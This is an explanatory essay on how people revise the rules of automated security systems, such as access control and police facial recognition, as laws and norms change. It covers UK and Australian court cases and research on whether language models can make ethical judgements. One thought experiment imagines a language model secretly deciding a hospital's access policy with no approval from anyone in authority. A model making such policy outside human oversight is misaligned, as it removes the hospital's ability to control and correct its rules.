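# Human oversight and revision of policy in automated security systems as laws and norms change

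## What automated security systems decide and who sets their rules

An automated security system is software, often with cameras or door readers attached, that permits, blocks, flags or reports what people do. Banks, hospitals, schools, police forces and most large employers run at least one. Each system enforces a security policy, which is an organisation's decision about what to protect, from whom, how, and with how much burden on the people affected. Laws and social norms, which are shared expectations about acceptable conduct, shape that policy. When they change, the software keeps applying its existing rules until its owners update it. People who oversee these systems therefore have to revise the rules as well as check individual decisions.

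### From a blocked login back to the law

Suppose that a payroll clerk at a hospital tries to open a personnel file at 2.40 in the morning, and the system refuses. No person takes part in the refusal. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, describe the machinery for US federal agencies. A component called the policy enforcement point receives the clerk's request and passes it to a policy decision point. The decision point collects facts about the clerk, the file and the circumstances, tests them against a rule and returns an answer, which the enforcement point carries out. The rule might read:

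`permit if role = payroll and record = personnel and 07:00 <= time < 20:00`

The clerk meets the conditions on role and record and fails the one on time.

That line is an enforced rule, the form in which software applies a policy. An enforced rule can also be a threshold, a watchlist, a prompt to a language model or a trained model. Practitioners call a policy "policy-as-code" when staff write it, as here, in a language that software can execute and test.

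The machine's rule may come from a sentence in a staff handbook, perhaps "payroll staff may open personnel files for their work, during working hours". Hu and colleagues call this a natural-language policy and warn that such policies may be ambiguous and hard to put into a form that a machine can enforce. For example, somebody had to turn "working hours" into 07:00 and 20:00, possibly an engineer who never spoke to the payroll office. A clerk finishing the month's pay run at night is probably doing something the handbook's author would have allowed.

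Ferraiolo, Voas and Hurlburt observe in *A Matter of Policy* that system policies can come from business culture as well as from laws and regulations. Both shape the rules in the clerk's case. Data protection law requires the hospital to keep staff records secure. The limit on hours is not set by statute but comes from an expectation that office staff work by day, which makes a login at night look suspicious.

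Published standards do not set these rules either. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires an organisation to keep its access policy consistent with applicable law and designate an official to manage it. The organisation must also review the policy at intervals and after particular events, such as a change in the law. But the catalogue leaves the organisation to specify how often to review the policy, which events require a review and who approves new accounts. The measure on usage conditions, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, mentions limits by day of the week or time of day but also leaves the choice of limit to the organisation. The official who manages the policy is not necessarily its policy owner, the named person with authority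 to adopt, change or withdraw it.

The hospital could drop fixed hours and look for unusual behaviour instead. A related measure in the catalogue, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-2(12): Account Monitoring for Atypical Usage*, has organisations watch for logins at times or from places that are unusual for that person. A night login would then set off an alert for a clerk who never works nights, but not for one who often does. This treats the night worker better, but nobody wrote down the hours that now apply to her, because the software derived them from a record of her habits. According to the measure's guidance, such monitoring may also create privacy risks.

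### The main kinds of system

Access control, as in the clerk's case, determines who may open a file, use a network or enter through a door. The security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's networks, uses software for alert triage and automatic response. The software ranks incoming alerts, closes those it scores as harmless, and may respond to others by locking an account or disconnecting a computer. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (Malatji, 2025) attributes the demand for such tools to the volume of incidents and a shortage of skilled staff.

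Fraud screening systems score payments, claims or applications and hold back those that resemble earlier fraud. Workplace and school monitoring systems scan messages, browsing and device activity for signs of data theft, cheating or self-harm, and report what they find to a manager or the school.

Camera systems search images for weapons or for particular faces. Police in England and Wales use three types of facial recognition, according to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition*. In retrospective searches, trained staff compare an image from an investigation, such as a still from a shop's camera, with custody photographs. Live systems compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. With operator-initiated recognition, an officer photographs a person to check who they are.

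### A single case and the policy for all cases

A manager who writes "no badge, no entry" sets a rule for every case at that door, including some the manager never imagined. A guard can still make an exception in a single case, such as letting in a nurse without her badge. When software enforces the rule, the guard loses that discretion, so the choice of rule, which is often the choice of a single number, matters more.

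Face matching is a clear example because its errors are easy to count. The software scores the similarity of two photographs and returns a match only if the score passes a threshold set by the operator. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives (innocent people or harmless events flagged as threats), while raising it produces more false negatives (real threats the system fails to flag), which here are people the police want to find. Britain's National Physical Laboratory, in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), measured both kinds of error in the software that UK forces use to search the custody photographs in the shared Police National Database. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a test database of about 180,000 images. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

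| Face-match threshold | False negatives (person in the database, search missed them) | False positives (person not in the database, search returned someone else) | False positives when the photograph showed a Black woman | False positives when the photograph showed a White woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |

A false positive in such a search directly harms somebody in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the photograph. Most of the people whom a search wrongly returns share the sex and ethnic group of the person in the photograph, so at 0.80 Black women with a custody record bear far more of this risk than White women do. The stricter setting of 0.90 removes that disparity but leaves another in how often the software finds the right person. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of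 the White ones and 87% of the Black ones. Missed matches mainly harm victims and the public.

Neither a threshold of 0.90 nor one of 0.80 is technically correct. If half of all searches concern people who are in the database, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 adds about 36 correct matches and about 14 false ones per thousand searches. If only one search in ten concerns someone in the database, the same change adds 7 correct matches and 24 false ones. Whoever picks the threshold has to decide how many wrongly suspected people to accept for each additional offender identified, and that decision cannot be derived from laboratory measurements. Essex Police describe the same trade-off to the public in plain terms in *LFR understanding the results* (2026).

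In the UK, senior police officers have decided where to set the threshold for a facial recognition match. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the disparities in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. It reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

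We can't tell from that drop how many good leads the forces lost, because some of the vanished matches were surely false. In the laboratory the strict setting still found more than nine people in ten, but the volunteers' photographs were in focus and generally good, while the images police submit in real cases vary in quality. The real database, with more than 19 million photographs, is also about a hundred times larger than the test one. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people officers had questioned after a false match. The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use.

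A watchlist involves a similar choice, and its length matters as well as the names on it. The National Physical Laboratory, in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), tested a live system at a threshold that some forces have used. With 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the laboratory expects about one false alert for every 5,700 passers-by who are not on it. With 1,800 faces, it expects one in 57,000. If 38,000 people passed the cameras in a day, roughly the crowd on one of the test days in Oxford Street, the longer list would produce six or seven false alerts and the shorter one probably one or none. These estimates are rough because they rest on seven false alerts from three volunteers, but it is clear enough that each name police add to a list slightly raises the chance that an officer stops someone who is not on it.

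List length can also affect whether a system counts as fair. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests keeping false alerts below one in a thousand in most operations. At a slightly lower threshold than the one above, the laboratory estimated a false alert rate for Black women of 2.7 in a thousand with the longer list and 0.27 with the shorter. The laboratory therefore judged the same software, at the same threshold, inequitable with the longer list and equitable with the shorter. In *Key performance metrics*, the college also warns forces and vendors against concentrating on the number of people recognised, because false alerts may then grow beyond what officers can manage.

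Several parties help set such rules: the supplier that builds the software, the body that recommends a limit on errors, the police chiefs who order a threshold, and the force that draws up the list. In May 2026, *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* (Biometric Update) reported that legislators had not settled the matter and that, without a legal standard, forces were taking different approaches to making sure their systems performed properly.

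### Automation, autonomy and the position of the human

An automated system carries out a task that its designers specified in advance, while an autonomous one adapts, working out how to reach a goal in situations they did not program. The clerk's login rule is fully automated but not at all autonomous. Vendors tend to use the two terms interchangeably. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, takes the distinction from robotics and sets out six levels for tools that test and secure computer systems. At level 0, a person works without tools. At level 2, the software suggests a plan and a person carries it out. At level 3, it runs whole sequences of actions in well-defined situations but needs a person for unusual cases. At level 5, it does everything, in all conditions, without help.

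Mayoral-Vilches worries that buyers who mistake an automated tool for an autonomous one will withdraw supervision where they most need it. His example is XBOW, a system that searches for security flaws. Its maker advertised it as needing no human input, but the company's security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. His 2025 ratings of particular products are out of date, but the distinction between automated and autonomous tools is still useful. Malatji proposes a coarser scale of assisted, augmented and autonomous tools, meant to let an organisation delegate more to them as its security practice matures. He has not yet tested the scheme in a working operations centre.

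Security systems differ in whether a person can stop them, separately from how much they adapt. Suppose a laptop starts encrypting files as ransomware does. With a human in the loop, the system proposes disconnecting the laptop and cannot act until an analyst approves. With a human on the loop, it disconnects the laptop at once while an analyst watches and can reverse the step. With the human out of the loop, it disconnects the laptop with nobody watching, so a mistake lasts until the laptop's owner complains. If the system waits for approval, the organisation may lose its files, but if it acts at once, it may cut off a doctor in the middle of a consultation. Mayoral-Vilches uses "in the loop" more loosely, for any point at which a person holds a veto, including review after the event. The narrower sense is better for security work because a veto after the event cannot prevent the system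 from locking someone out.

These positions apply to individual actions, so one product may combine several. A live facial recognition system scans every passer-by without anyone's approval, but an officer decides whether to stop a person it flags. In retrospective searches, more than one officer typically examines the candidates. The Home Office relied on this when it told Wilding and Boffey that there is human involvement at every step. But those officers see only the candidates that pass a threshold they do not choose, so they are in the loop for individual cases but have no say over the policy. Experiments on human reviewers can measure how reliably they catch false matches.

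Any organisation that runs an automated security system has to work out what it can delegate. Delegation means giving a task to another agent while keeping, or trying to shed, responsibility for the result. The organisation might delegate a single decision, the ethical judgement within it, or the rewriting of the rule itself. It also has to work out how people can keep the rules current, so that somebody with the authority to change them notices when, for example, a rule that sets working hours as 07:00 to 20:00 no longer matches the hours people work.

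## How changes in law and social norms make a security policy out of date

The hospital's rule that payroll staff may open personnel files between 07:00 and 20:00 can become wrong without anyone editing it. Parliament might give employees a stronger right to flexible hours, or managers might start expecting payroll staff to finish their work at home in the evening. The software would keep refusing logins outside those hours, and its logs would look normal.

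### Four sources of change

Legislators normally debate a new statute in public and set the date it takes effect, so a policy owner has the new wording to work from and some time to prepare.

A court can change what an old statute requires while its wording stays the same. Judges rule on past events, often from years earlier, so an organisation may learn that a rule it believed lawful had been unlawful all along.

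A regulator's guidance explains how the regulator intends to apply the law. It seldom binds a court, but an organisation that ignores it risks an investigation. Prosecutors sometimes publish policies on whom they will charge, and these have a similar effect.

Social norms can shift without any change in the law. These shifts have no set date, so an organisation may learn of one only from complaints, press reports or staff who have started to work around a rule.

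Any of these changes can leave a rule too lax or too strict. A rule that is too lax lets the organisation do something that the law or the public no longer accepts, such as adding people to a watchlist on a vague suspicion. A rule that is too strict blocks or reports people whose conduct has become lawful or ordinary. Courts probably see more of the lax rules, because campaigners and regulators bring cases about them. People affected by a strict rule, such as a pupil whose essay sets off an alert, may not know that the rule exists.

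### What the Bridges appeal faulted

South Wales Police began using live facial recognition at public events in May 2017. By April 2019 the force had deployed it about 50 times and scanned an estimated 500,000 faces, comparing them with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. The force relied on general police powers, data protection law, a government code on surveillance cameras and its own internal documents. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had twice been near the cameras in Cardiff, argued that these did not give the police a proper legal basis.

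The High Court dismissed Edward Bridges's claim in September 2019. Eleven months later, the Court of Appeal unanimously accepted three of his five grounds, according to the press summary of *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020). The most important concerned Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Police may interfere with that right only "in accordance with the law", which requires, among other things, accessible rules that limit what officers can do. The force had no clear guidance on whom it could put on a watchlist or where it could place the cameras. One watchlist category, "other persons where intelligence is required", could include almost anyone.

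The judges also faulted the force's data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of privacy risks, because it was based on the assumption that the cameras did not infringe Article 8. They found that the force had also breached its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The High Court had excused this because nobody had suggested such a bias when the trial of the cameras began. The appeal judges found no clear evidence of bias, but they held that the force should have checked for it.

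Bridges lost on proportionality because the Court of Appeal agreed with the lower court that the potential benefits were great and the effect on him minor. The force could therefore keep using the cameras if it wrote better rules for them. Officers who checked each match would never have discovered the problem with the rules, because a match can be accurate even when the person should not be on the list.

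### The Metropolitan Police rewrite their policy

London's Metropolitan Police moved from trials to regular use of live facial recognition in January 2020, seven months before the Bridges appeal ruling. The force was still using its initial policy framework on 23 February 2024, when the system matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, with a picture of his brother. Officers near London Bridge doubted he was the man on the watchlist but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints.

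The force decided in March to review its policy. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who directs the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, began a legal challenge in May. The force then accepted that parts of the policy were unclear and might look more permissive than it intended. It later paid Thompson a settlement.

The new policy took effect on 11 September 2024. It allows live facial recognition in three situations:

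- at crime hotspots, and at places where missing people are likely to be
- to protect critical infrastructure, or a public event that intelligence suggests is under threat
- at a place where specific intelligence suggests that someone eligible for a watchlist will be.

A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across that ranks in the top quarter of its police district for crime or for the growth of crime. The watchlist for a hotspot can include people suspected of the types of offence common there. It can also include people wanted by the courts or suspected of serious crime, whether or not they have any link to the area. A senior officer must refuse any disproportionate deployment. Big Brother Watch credits the legal challenge with removing some broad watchlist categories, including "associates" of others on the list.

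### The High Court ruling of April 2026

In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the claimants argued that the new policy still left officers free to choose almost any busy place in London. The High Court rejected their claim on 21 April 2026. The two judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), asked whether the policy gave officers so much discretion that its scope depended on their will. A broad power can pass this test if rules prevent officers from using it on a whim.

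The claimants' expert calculated that the hotspot rule allowed cameras in 85% of the police district, or 62% on a later estimate. The judges refused to admit his reports, saying he had examined only one condition, whereas an officer must have a permitted purpose, a permitted place, a properly drawn watchlist and a proportionate deployment. With those other limits, a rule can cover most of a city without being arbitrary. The claimants also objected that the definition of a hotspot lets police draw on "operational experience". The judges read this as the force's accumulated knowledge of crime in London, not one officer's hunch.

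They concluded that all this was "a long way from Bridges". In Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, barristers write that detailed and careful policies are the easiest to defend in court.

The ruling leaves many questions undecided, mainly because the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate and made only what the judges called "thin" submissions on race discrimination. The judges also declined to speculate about permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon, and examined only the policy's text, not how officers apply it.

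Holgate and Farbey came close to criticising the force over its watchlists. In 2023 and 2024 these held roughly 10,000 to 17,000 names, and some lists used at different locations were exactly the same length. The judges agreed that coincidence does not easily explain this, and that the force may have used one list twice, but they reached no conclusion because the claimants had not properly pleaded the point. The lists were also at least twelve times as long as those in South Wales. The judges were not persuaded that any material factor had changed much since Bridges, but longer lists do produce more false alerts, as the National Physical Laboratory's tests showed. In practice false alerts were rare, at about one for every 33,000 faces between January and early September 2024.

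Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *Just saying*, treat these gaps as questions for others to take up. They cite evidence from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the statutory equality body, that the force's positive identifications averaged 0.06% of the watchlist's length, or about six people for every 10,000 names. They also note that two safeguards conflict. The force must delete each watchlist within 24 hours, which protects the people on it but prevents anyone from checking later how officers compiled the list or whom the cameras missed.

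William Page, a law lecturer, writes on the media law blog Inforrm that Thompson intends to appeal. Big Brother Watch has been raising money to support Thompson, who needs a court's permission to appeal. It is unclear whether he has obtained it. The force can rely on the April ruling in the meantime, though Bridges also lost in the High Court before he won on appeal. Page argues that even if the ruling stands, the force will have to amend its policy, which deals mainly with mobile cameras, as it installs permanent ones.

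### The government's plan for a statute

On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate on facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the existing rules as a patchwork and promises a specific law, independent testing for bias, a new legal code of practice for police and a separate code for businesses. An independent watchdog would oversee police forces and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

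The planned law would let police use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people could be in the area. Bridges's lawyers had asked for a similar test, a reasonable suspicion or real probability that the people sought might be there, but neither court thought the law required it. London's current policy lets officers add people wanted by the courts to a hotspot watchlist without a reason to expect them nearby. The new statute could forbid deployments that this policy allows, depending on how Parliament words it. A force that assumed the April ruling had settled the law might have to rewrite its rules again.

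The plan still lacks detail. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed it in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards would be in the statute and which in the code, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The government intends to legislate through the Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet put before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.

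Police have gone ahead with facial recognition without waiting for the statute. In September, IBTimes UK's *Met Police Pushes Ahead With Facial Recognition Rollout Despite Calls for Regulation* (2026) reported plans for live cameras in London's West End. By 20 November, 100 Metropolitan officers were trying out handheld facial recognition on the street.

### Bunnings and the question of consent

In Australia, a regulator and a tribunal applied the same statute to the same shop cameras and reached opposite conclusions on the main point. Bunnings, a hardware chain, used facial recognition in 62 shops between 2018 and 2021. The software checked every visitor's face against a database of people the company considered dangerous, including some who had threatened staff or were involved in organised theft. When it found a match, an employee compared the two images before anyone acted. The software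 deleted everyone else's data in an average of 4.17 milliseconds.

Australian privacy law treats a face image collected for biometric identification as sensitive information. A company normally needs consent to collect it. One exception applies when the company reasonably believes collection is necessary to prevent a serious threat to someone's safety, and another covers action against suspected unlawful activity. Bunnings could not realistically have asked every customer for consent, so the legality of its facial recognition system depended on these exceptions.

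| Date | What happened | What Bunnings could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2021 | The company ran the system | It had to tell customers and manage privacy risks. Nobody had ruled on whether the exceptions covered face matching in its shops. |
| November 2024 | The Privacy Commissioner found that it had collected faces without consent, given too little notice and governed the system poorly | The regulator considered the system unlawful. A tribunal could still review that finding. |
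| Early 2026 | The Administrative Review Tribunal reversed the finding on consent and upheld those on notice and governance | The exceptions had covered its system, on the facts of its own case. |
| Later in 2026 | The regulator revised its guidance for shops | The regulator would follow the tribunal's reading but assess each new system separately. |

The commissioner and the tribunal considered the same three factors: whether face matching suited the problem of repeat offenders, whether Bunnings had less intrusive alternatives, and whether the benefits justified the loss of privacy. But according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the commissioner asked whether the collection was necessary, while the tribunal asked whether the company had reasonably believed it was, given the facts at the time. The tribunal concluded that the company had, and disagreed with the commissioner on all three factors.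 A careful lawyer in 2018 could not have predicted with much confidence which view would prevail.

Bunnings could more easily have foreseen the duties it did breach. The regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), stressed that the tribunal had upheld its findings on notice and that the company should have done a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment. Bunnings could have put up clearer signs and written that assessment in 2018, regardless of what a tribunal later decided about consent.

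Evidence of how the company had chosen the system, weighed alternatives and considered privacy risks was also a key part of the tribunal's decision on consent, according to Gilbert + Tobin. A retailer with an identical system and no such evidence might well have lost. But the tribunal also found the company's privacy procedures ad hoc and reactive, which counted against it on another question.

When the OAIC announced its revised guidance, it said that Australian law requires a precautionary approach and that each retailer must assess its own case, so other shops cannot simply copy Bunnings. The commissioner made a separate finding against Kmart in August 2025, and the tribunal will hear that case in early 2027. New legislation might make both decisions out of date. The Australian government committed in 2023 to new protections on facial recognition but has yet to implement them, according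 to LSJ, a journal for lawyers.

### Two rules that became too strict

A network scan sends messages to a range of computers to see which services respond and whether any has a known flaw. Attackers do this before a break-in, and security researchers do it to warn the owners. A company might reasonably have set its software to treat every scan as an attack, block the source and prepare a police report.

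In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The department defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to improve security. Looking for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify. Congress had not changed the statute, but the Supreme Court had narrowed part of it a year earlier in *Van Buren v. United States*, when it held that a police officer did not violate the Act by misusing a database he had permission to search.

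Under the charging policy, companies can still block the source of a scan or sue, and state prosecutors can still apply state law. The automatic block could therefore stay, but the automatic report to the police needed review because it might accuse someone whom federal prosecutors had decided not to charge. Software can't easily identify such people, because a researcher's scan and a thief's may look identical on the network, and the policy depends on what the person meant to do with the results. An analyst could at least check whether the sender had identified themselves or tried to report a flaw.

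Gaggle, a US company that monitors pupils' school accounts for signs of danger, changed its rules without any change in the law. Its software used to flag words such as "gay" and "lesbian" because the company reasoned that LGBTQ pupils face a higher risk of bullying and self-harm. Critics said this singled out the pupils it was meant to protect and could reveal their sexuality to school staff or parents. The education news site The 74 reported in early 2023 that Gaggle had dropped the words from its list. The company attributed the decision to society's greater acceptance of LGBTQ young people, not to the criticism.

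That explanation is open to doubt. A pupil who wrote "gay" in an essay was no more dangerous before the change than after it, so the rule may have been wrong from the start. Acceptance also did not grow everywhere in the country. In 2022 Florida's legislature restricted teaching about sexual orientation in schools, while Gaggle's critics were complaining about its word list. A supplier that keeps one list for schools across the country has to take a side in these disagreements, even if its staff regard the list as a technical setting.

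### Borders, dates and reversals

A company that works in several countries may need different rules for the same camera. An Australian retailer now has a tribunal's interpretation of the consent exceptions and new guidance. New Zealand's privacy commissioner has accepted a supermarket chain's trial under that country's law, and British shops are still waiting for the government to write a code. The company could apply the strictest rules everywhere, which is simple but gives staff less protection than some countries' laws allow. If it varies the rules by country, someone has to keep every version current, and language models make mistakes about which law applies.

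Start dates cause trouble even within one country. The British plan of November 2026 is an announcement, so a police force that treated it as law would have no legal text to follow. But a force that ignored it might buy cameras and then find that it could use them in fewer places than it had expected. The European Union has also changed some of the start dates in its AI Act.

An old rule can still matter after its replacement takes effect. The High Court in London assessed only the policy of September 2024, although officers had stopped Thompson seven months earlier under its predecessor. His claim about the earlier policy ended in the settlement. A force handling such a complaint has to know which policy, watchlist and threshold applied on the day. The threshold can change separately from the policy. The Metropolitan Police raised theirs from 0.60 in July 2024, while the old policy was still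 in force.

Court reversals are hard to plan for because they can go either way. South Wales Police won in 2019 and lost on the main point in 2020, while Bunnings lost in 2024 and won on its main point in 2026. An organisation generally has to comply with the latest binding decision, but it would be unwise to treat a decision under review as settled. If Bunnings had still been using its cameras in November 2024, it would have been sensible to switch them off in response to the commissioner's finding. After the tribunal's decision, keeping them off would have been stricter than the law required. The company might still have preferred to do so, since a legal exception permits face matching but does not require it.

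Changes in norms are harder to handle than changes in law, because people disagree about whether norms have changed and in which direction. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) reports strong public support for police facial recognition and a demand for stronger safeguards, based on consultation responses and a survey of 3,920 adults chosen to represent England and Wales. In Australia, the OAIC found that the share of people who rank facial recognition among the biggest privacy risks they face rose from 27% in 2023 to 45% in 2026. A policy owner can't tell from either result what to do about a particular camera, because people can worry about a technology and still want police to use it to find a rapist.

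The handheld trial in London has shown that people disagree about what the existing norm is. Big Brother Watch (2026) argues that people in Britain generally do not have to identify themselves to the police unless they have broken the law, and that a device that scans faces gives officers a power they never had. It wants police to halt new deployments at least until Parliament has legislated. It also says that Black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of handheld scans in South Wales, although they make up 7% of the population. That gap doesn't show why officers chose those people, since the people on the streets they patrol may differ from the wider population, but it is large enough to need an explanation. Supporters of the device could reply that officers have always been able to compare a face with a photograph, and that the device only makes this faster. But before the device,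 an officer who wanted a stranger's name usually had to ask for it, and the person could often refuse.

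## Whether ethical judgement can be delegated to software

Accuracy tests can't settle the dispute over handheld face scanners, because it is about which norm police officers should follow. Much other ethical work in security is more routine. "Ethical judgement" covers at least three tasks, and an organisation could hand one of them to software while keeping the rest:

- applying a settled rule, which means working out whether a case falls under a rule that someone with authority has adopted
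- weighing reasons in a case that the rule's author did not foresee
- choosing the norm that should govern everyone, when reasonable people want different ones.

### Two test cases

Suppose an ambulance brings an unconscious man to a hospital, and a nurse tries to open his record to check for drug allergies. The access system refuses because it lets nurses open records only for patients on their own ward, and nobody has assigned him to a ward yet. The system has applied its rule correctly, but almost anyone who weighed the reasons would open the record, because the wrong drug could kill him and the rule exists to protect patients like him. The hospital must also decide whether to let every clinician override the rule in an emergency, knowing that a few will use the override to read about a neighbour.

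In the other case, an engineer at the same hospital connects a language model to the access system and lets it decide every disputed request, and even what the policy on such requests should be. The model always decides as a wise panel of nurses, doctors, lawyers and patients would. Nobody with authority over the hospital's policy has approved this arrangement or knows about it. No real system is this good, but the example is useful because it rules out objections based on the model's mistakes.

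### Rules that run out

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why written rules leave some cases undecided. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this "open texture". General words have a core of settled meaning and an edge where they don't decide the case, and lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts. An argument against delegation builds on his point:

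1. No set of written rules settles every case in advance.
2. Settling the remaining cases takes judgement, which is more than following rules.
3. Software can only follow rules that someone has written.
4. Software therefore can't settle those cases well.

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) makes a version of this argument against weapons that choose their own targets.

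Few philosophers dispute that rules leave some cases unsettled. Even John Stuart Mill, who judged all conduct by a single principle, accepted that practical rules need exceptions. A hospital can write exceptions into a rule that limits nurses to the records of patients on their own ward. Many hospitals have an emergency override, known as "break-glass" access, which opens the record at once and logs the nurse's name for a later check. The software then only has to apply a rule, but the word "emergency" is itself open-textured, since it may or may not cover a patient in severe pain who can still speak.

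It is hard to say what ethical judgement consists of. If it means following rules too complicated to state, software might learn those rules from examples.

The claim that software can only follow written rules is much weaker than it was in 2015, because of language models. A model runs on written instructions, but these only specify arithmetic on numbers set during training. None of them is a rule about when a nurse may open a record. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall that researchers once expected machines to need a moral theory written in code or a new way of learning values. Instead, training on huge amounts of text and then on human feedback produced a fair amount of moral reasoning. Whether software can weigh reasons is therefore now an empirical question.

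### How well language models weigh reasons

Zhu and Lazar reused a set of ethical dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written marking schemes, each with 10 to 30 points that a good analysis should cover. When earlier researchers asked models to discuss the dilemmas, the models missed many of these points. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write marking schemes, and used another model to check how much of the philosophers' content appeared in them. The table shows results on 100 dilemmas for the three large models tested and one of the four small ones.

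| Model | Share of philosophers' points in the model's marking scheme | Score of the model's ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about morality much better than earlier tests suggested. The models also raised many relevant points that the philosophers had left out. But the small model wrote better marking schemes than Gemini, even though its ordinary answers were far worse. The new test may therefore mainly measure how readily a model lists considerations, which is easier than organising them into a decision. Zhu and Lazar likewise distinguish between knowing the considerations and using them to build a sound answer.

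Real cases also contain irrelevant detail. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gave eight models 1,000 short moral cases, with and without distractions such as an unrelated story or an old chat. The distractions changed how many morally relevant features the models listed but hardly changed the content of the lists. The researchers compared each model with itself, so a model that always missed the same feature would still have seemed consistent.

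A model can also change its verdict while listing the same considerations. Zhu and Lazar cite an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional text shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. This matters more for an access system, because it acts on the verdict.

*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) compared several language models' decisions to grant or deny access with the votes of ordinary users. In tasks without a detailed scenario, the models agreed with the majority 75% to 89% of the time, and different models had different biases. Agreement with the majority is weaker evidence of good judgement than it sounds, because most users may be careless about privacy.

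The nurse's case requires software to work out which facts matter and whether it needs more of them, a skill researchers have rarely tested. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 studies of models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025. Nearly all presented cases with the morally relevant facts already picked out, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) began to fill the gap with cases that mix relevant and irrelevant facts. But the moral question in the nurse's case is easy. The software has only a login, a missing ward number and perhaps a line of typed text to go on, and a nosy colleague could type the same line. Checking whether an ambulance had just arrived would probably help it more than finer reasoning about privacy.

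The argument that rules can't cover every case doesn't apply to the unauthorised judge, which handles unforeseen cases as well as the panel would. Any objection to that judge needs a different basis.

### The case for delegation

The case for letting software decide starts from fairness. People in the same position should get the same treatment, but human judges, guards and analysts often treat them differently. Software can apply one standard to everyone and decide within seconds. Purves and colleagues criticize autonomous weapons but accept that machines don't get tired, bored or angry.

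Experiments on judges support part of this. Earlier researchers gave 31 US federal judges a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, varying whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. The defendant's character influenced the judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, as law students had done in the same experiment, and Posner and Saran could not prompt it into behaving like a judge.

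In another experiment, which Posner described in an April 2026 lecture, human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models made no mistakes.

Models' sentences also varied less than judges' in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), which compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, involving rape and violence. The models' sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers suggest that well-prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately than people, but being close to the average doesn't make a sentence just. A machine that gives much the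 same middling sentence every time will be closer to the average than most individuals are. If judges as a group are too harsh, a model that matches them will be too harsh in every case.

It is also unclear whether ignoring sympathy is a virtue. Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. A *Washington Post* column excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* says the result reveals human judges' fallibility, their superior wisdom, or perhaps both. A strictly rule-bound judge would give two equally guilty defendants the same sentence, but would also keep the nurse locked out. Consistency is a good reason to let software apply rules, provided somebody has written the exceptions.

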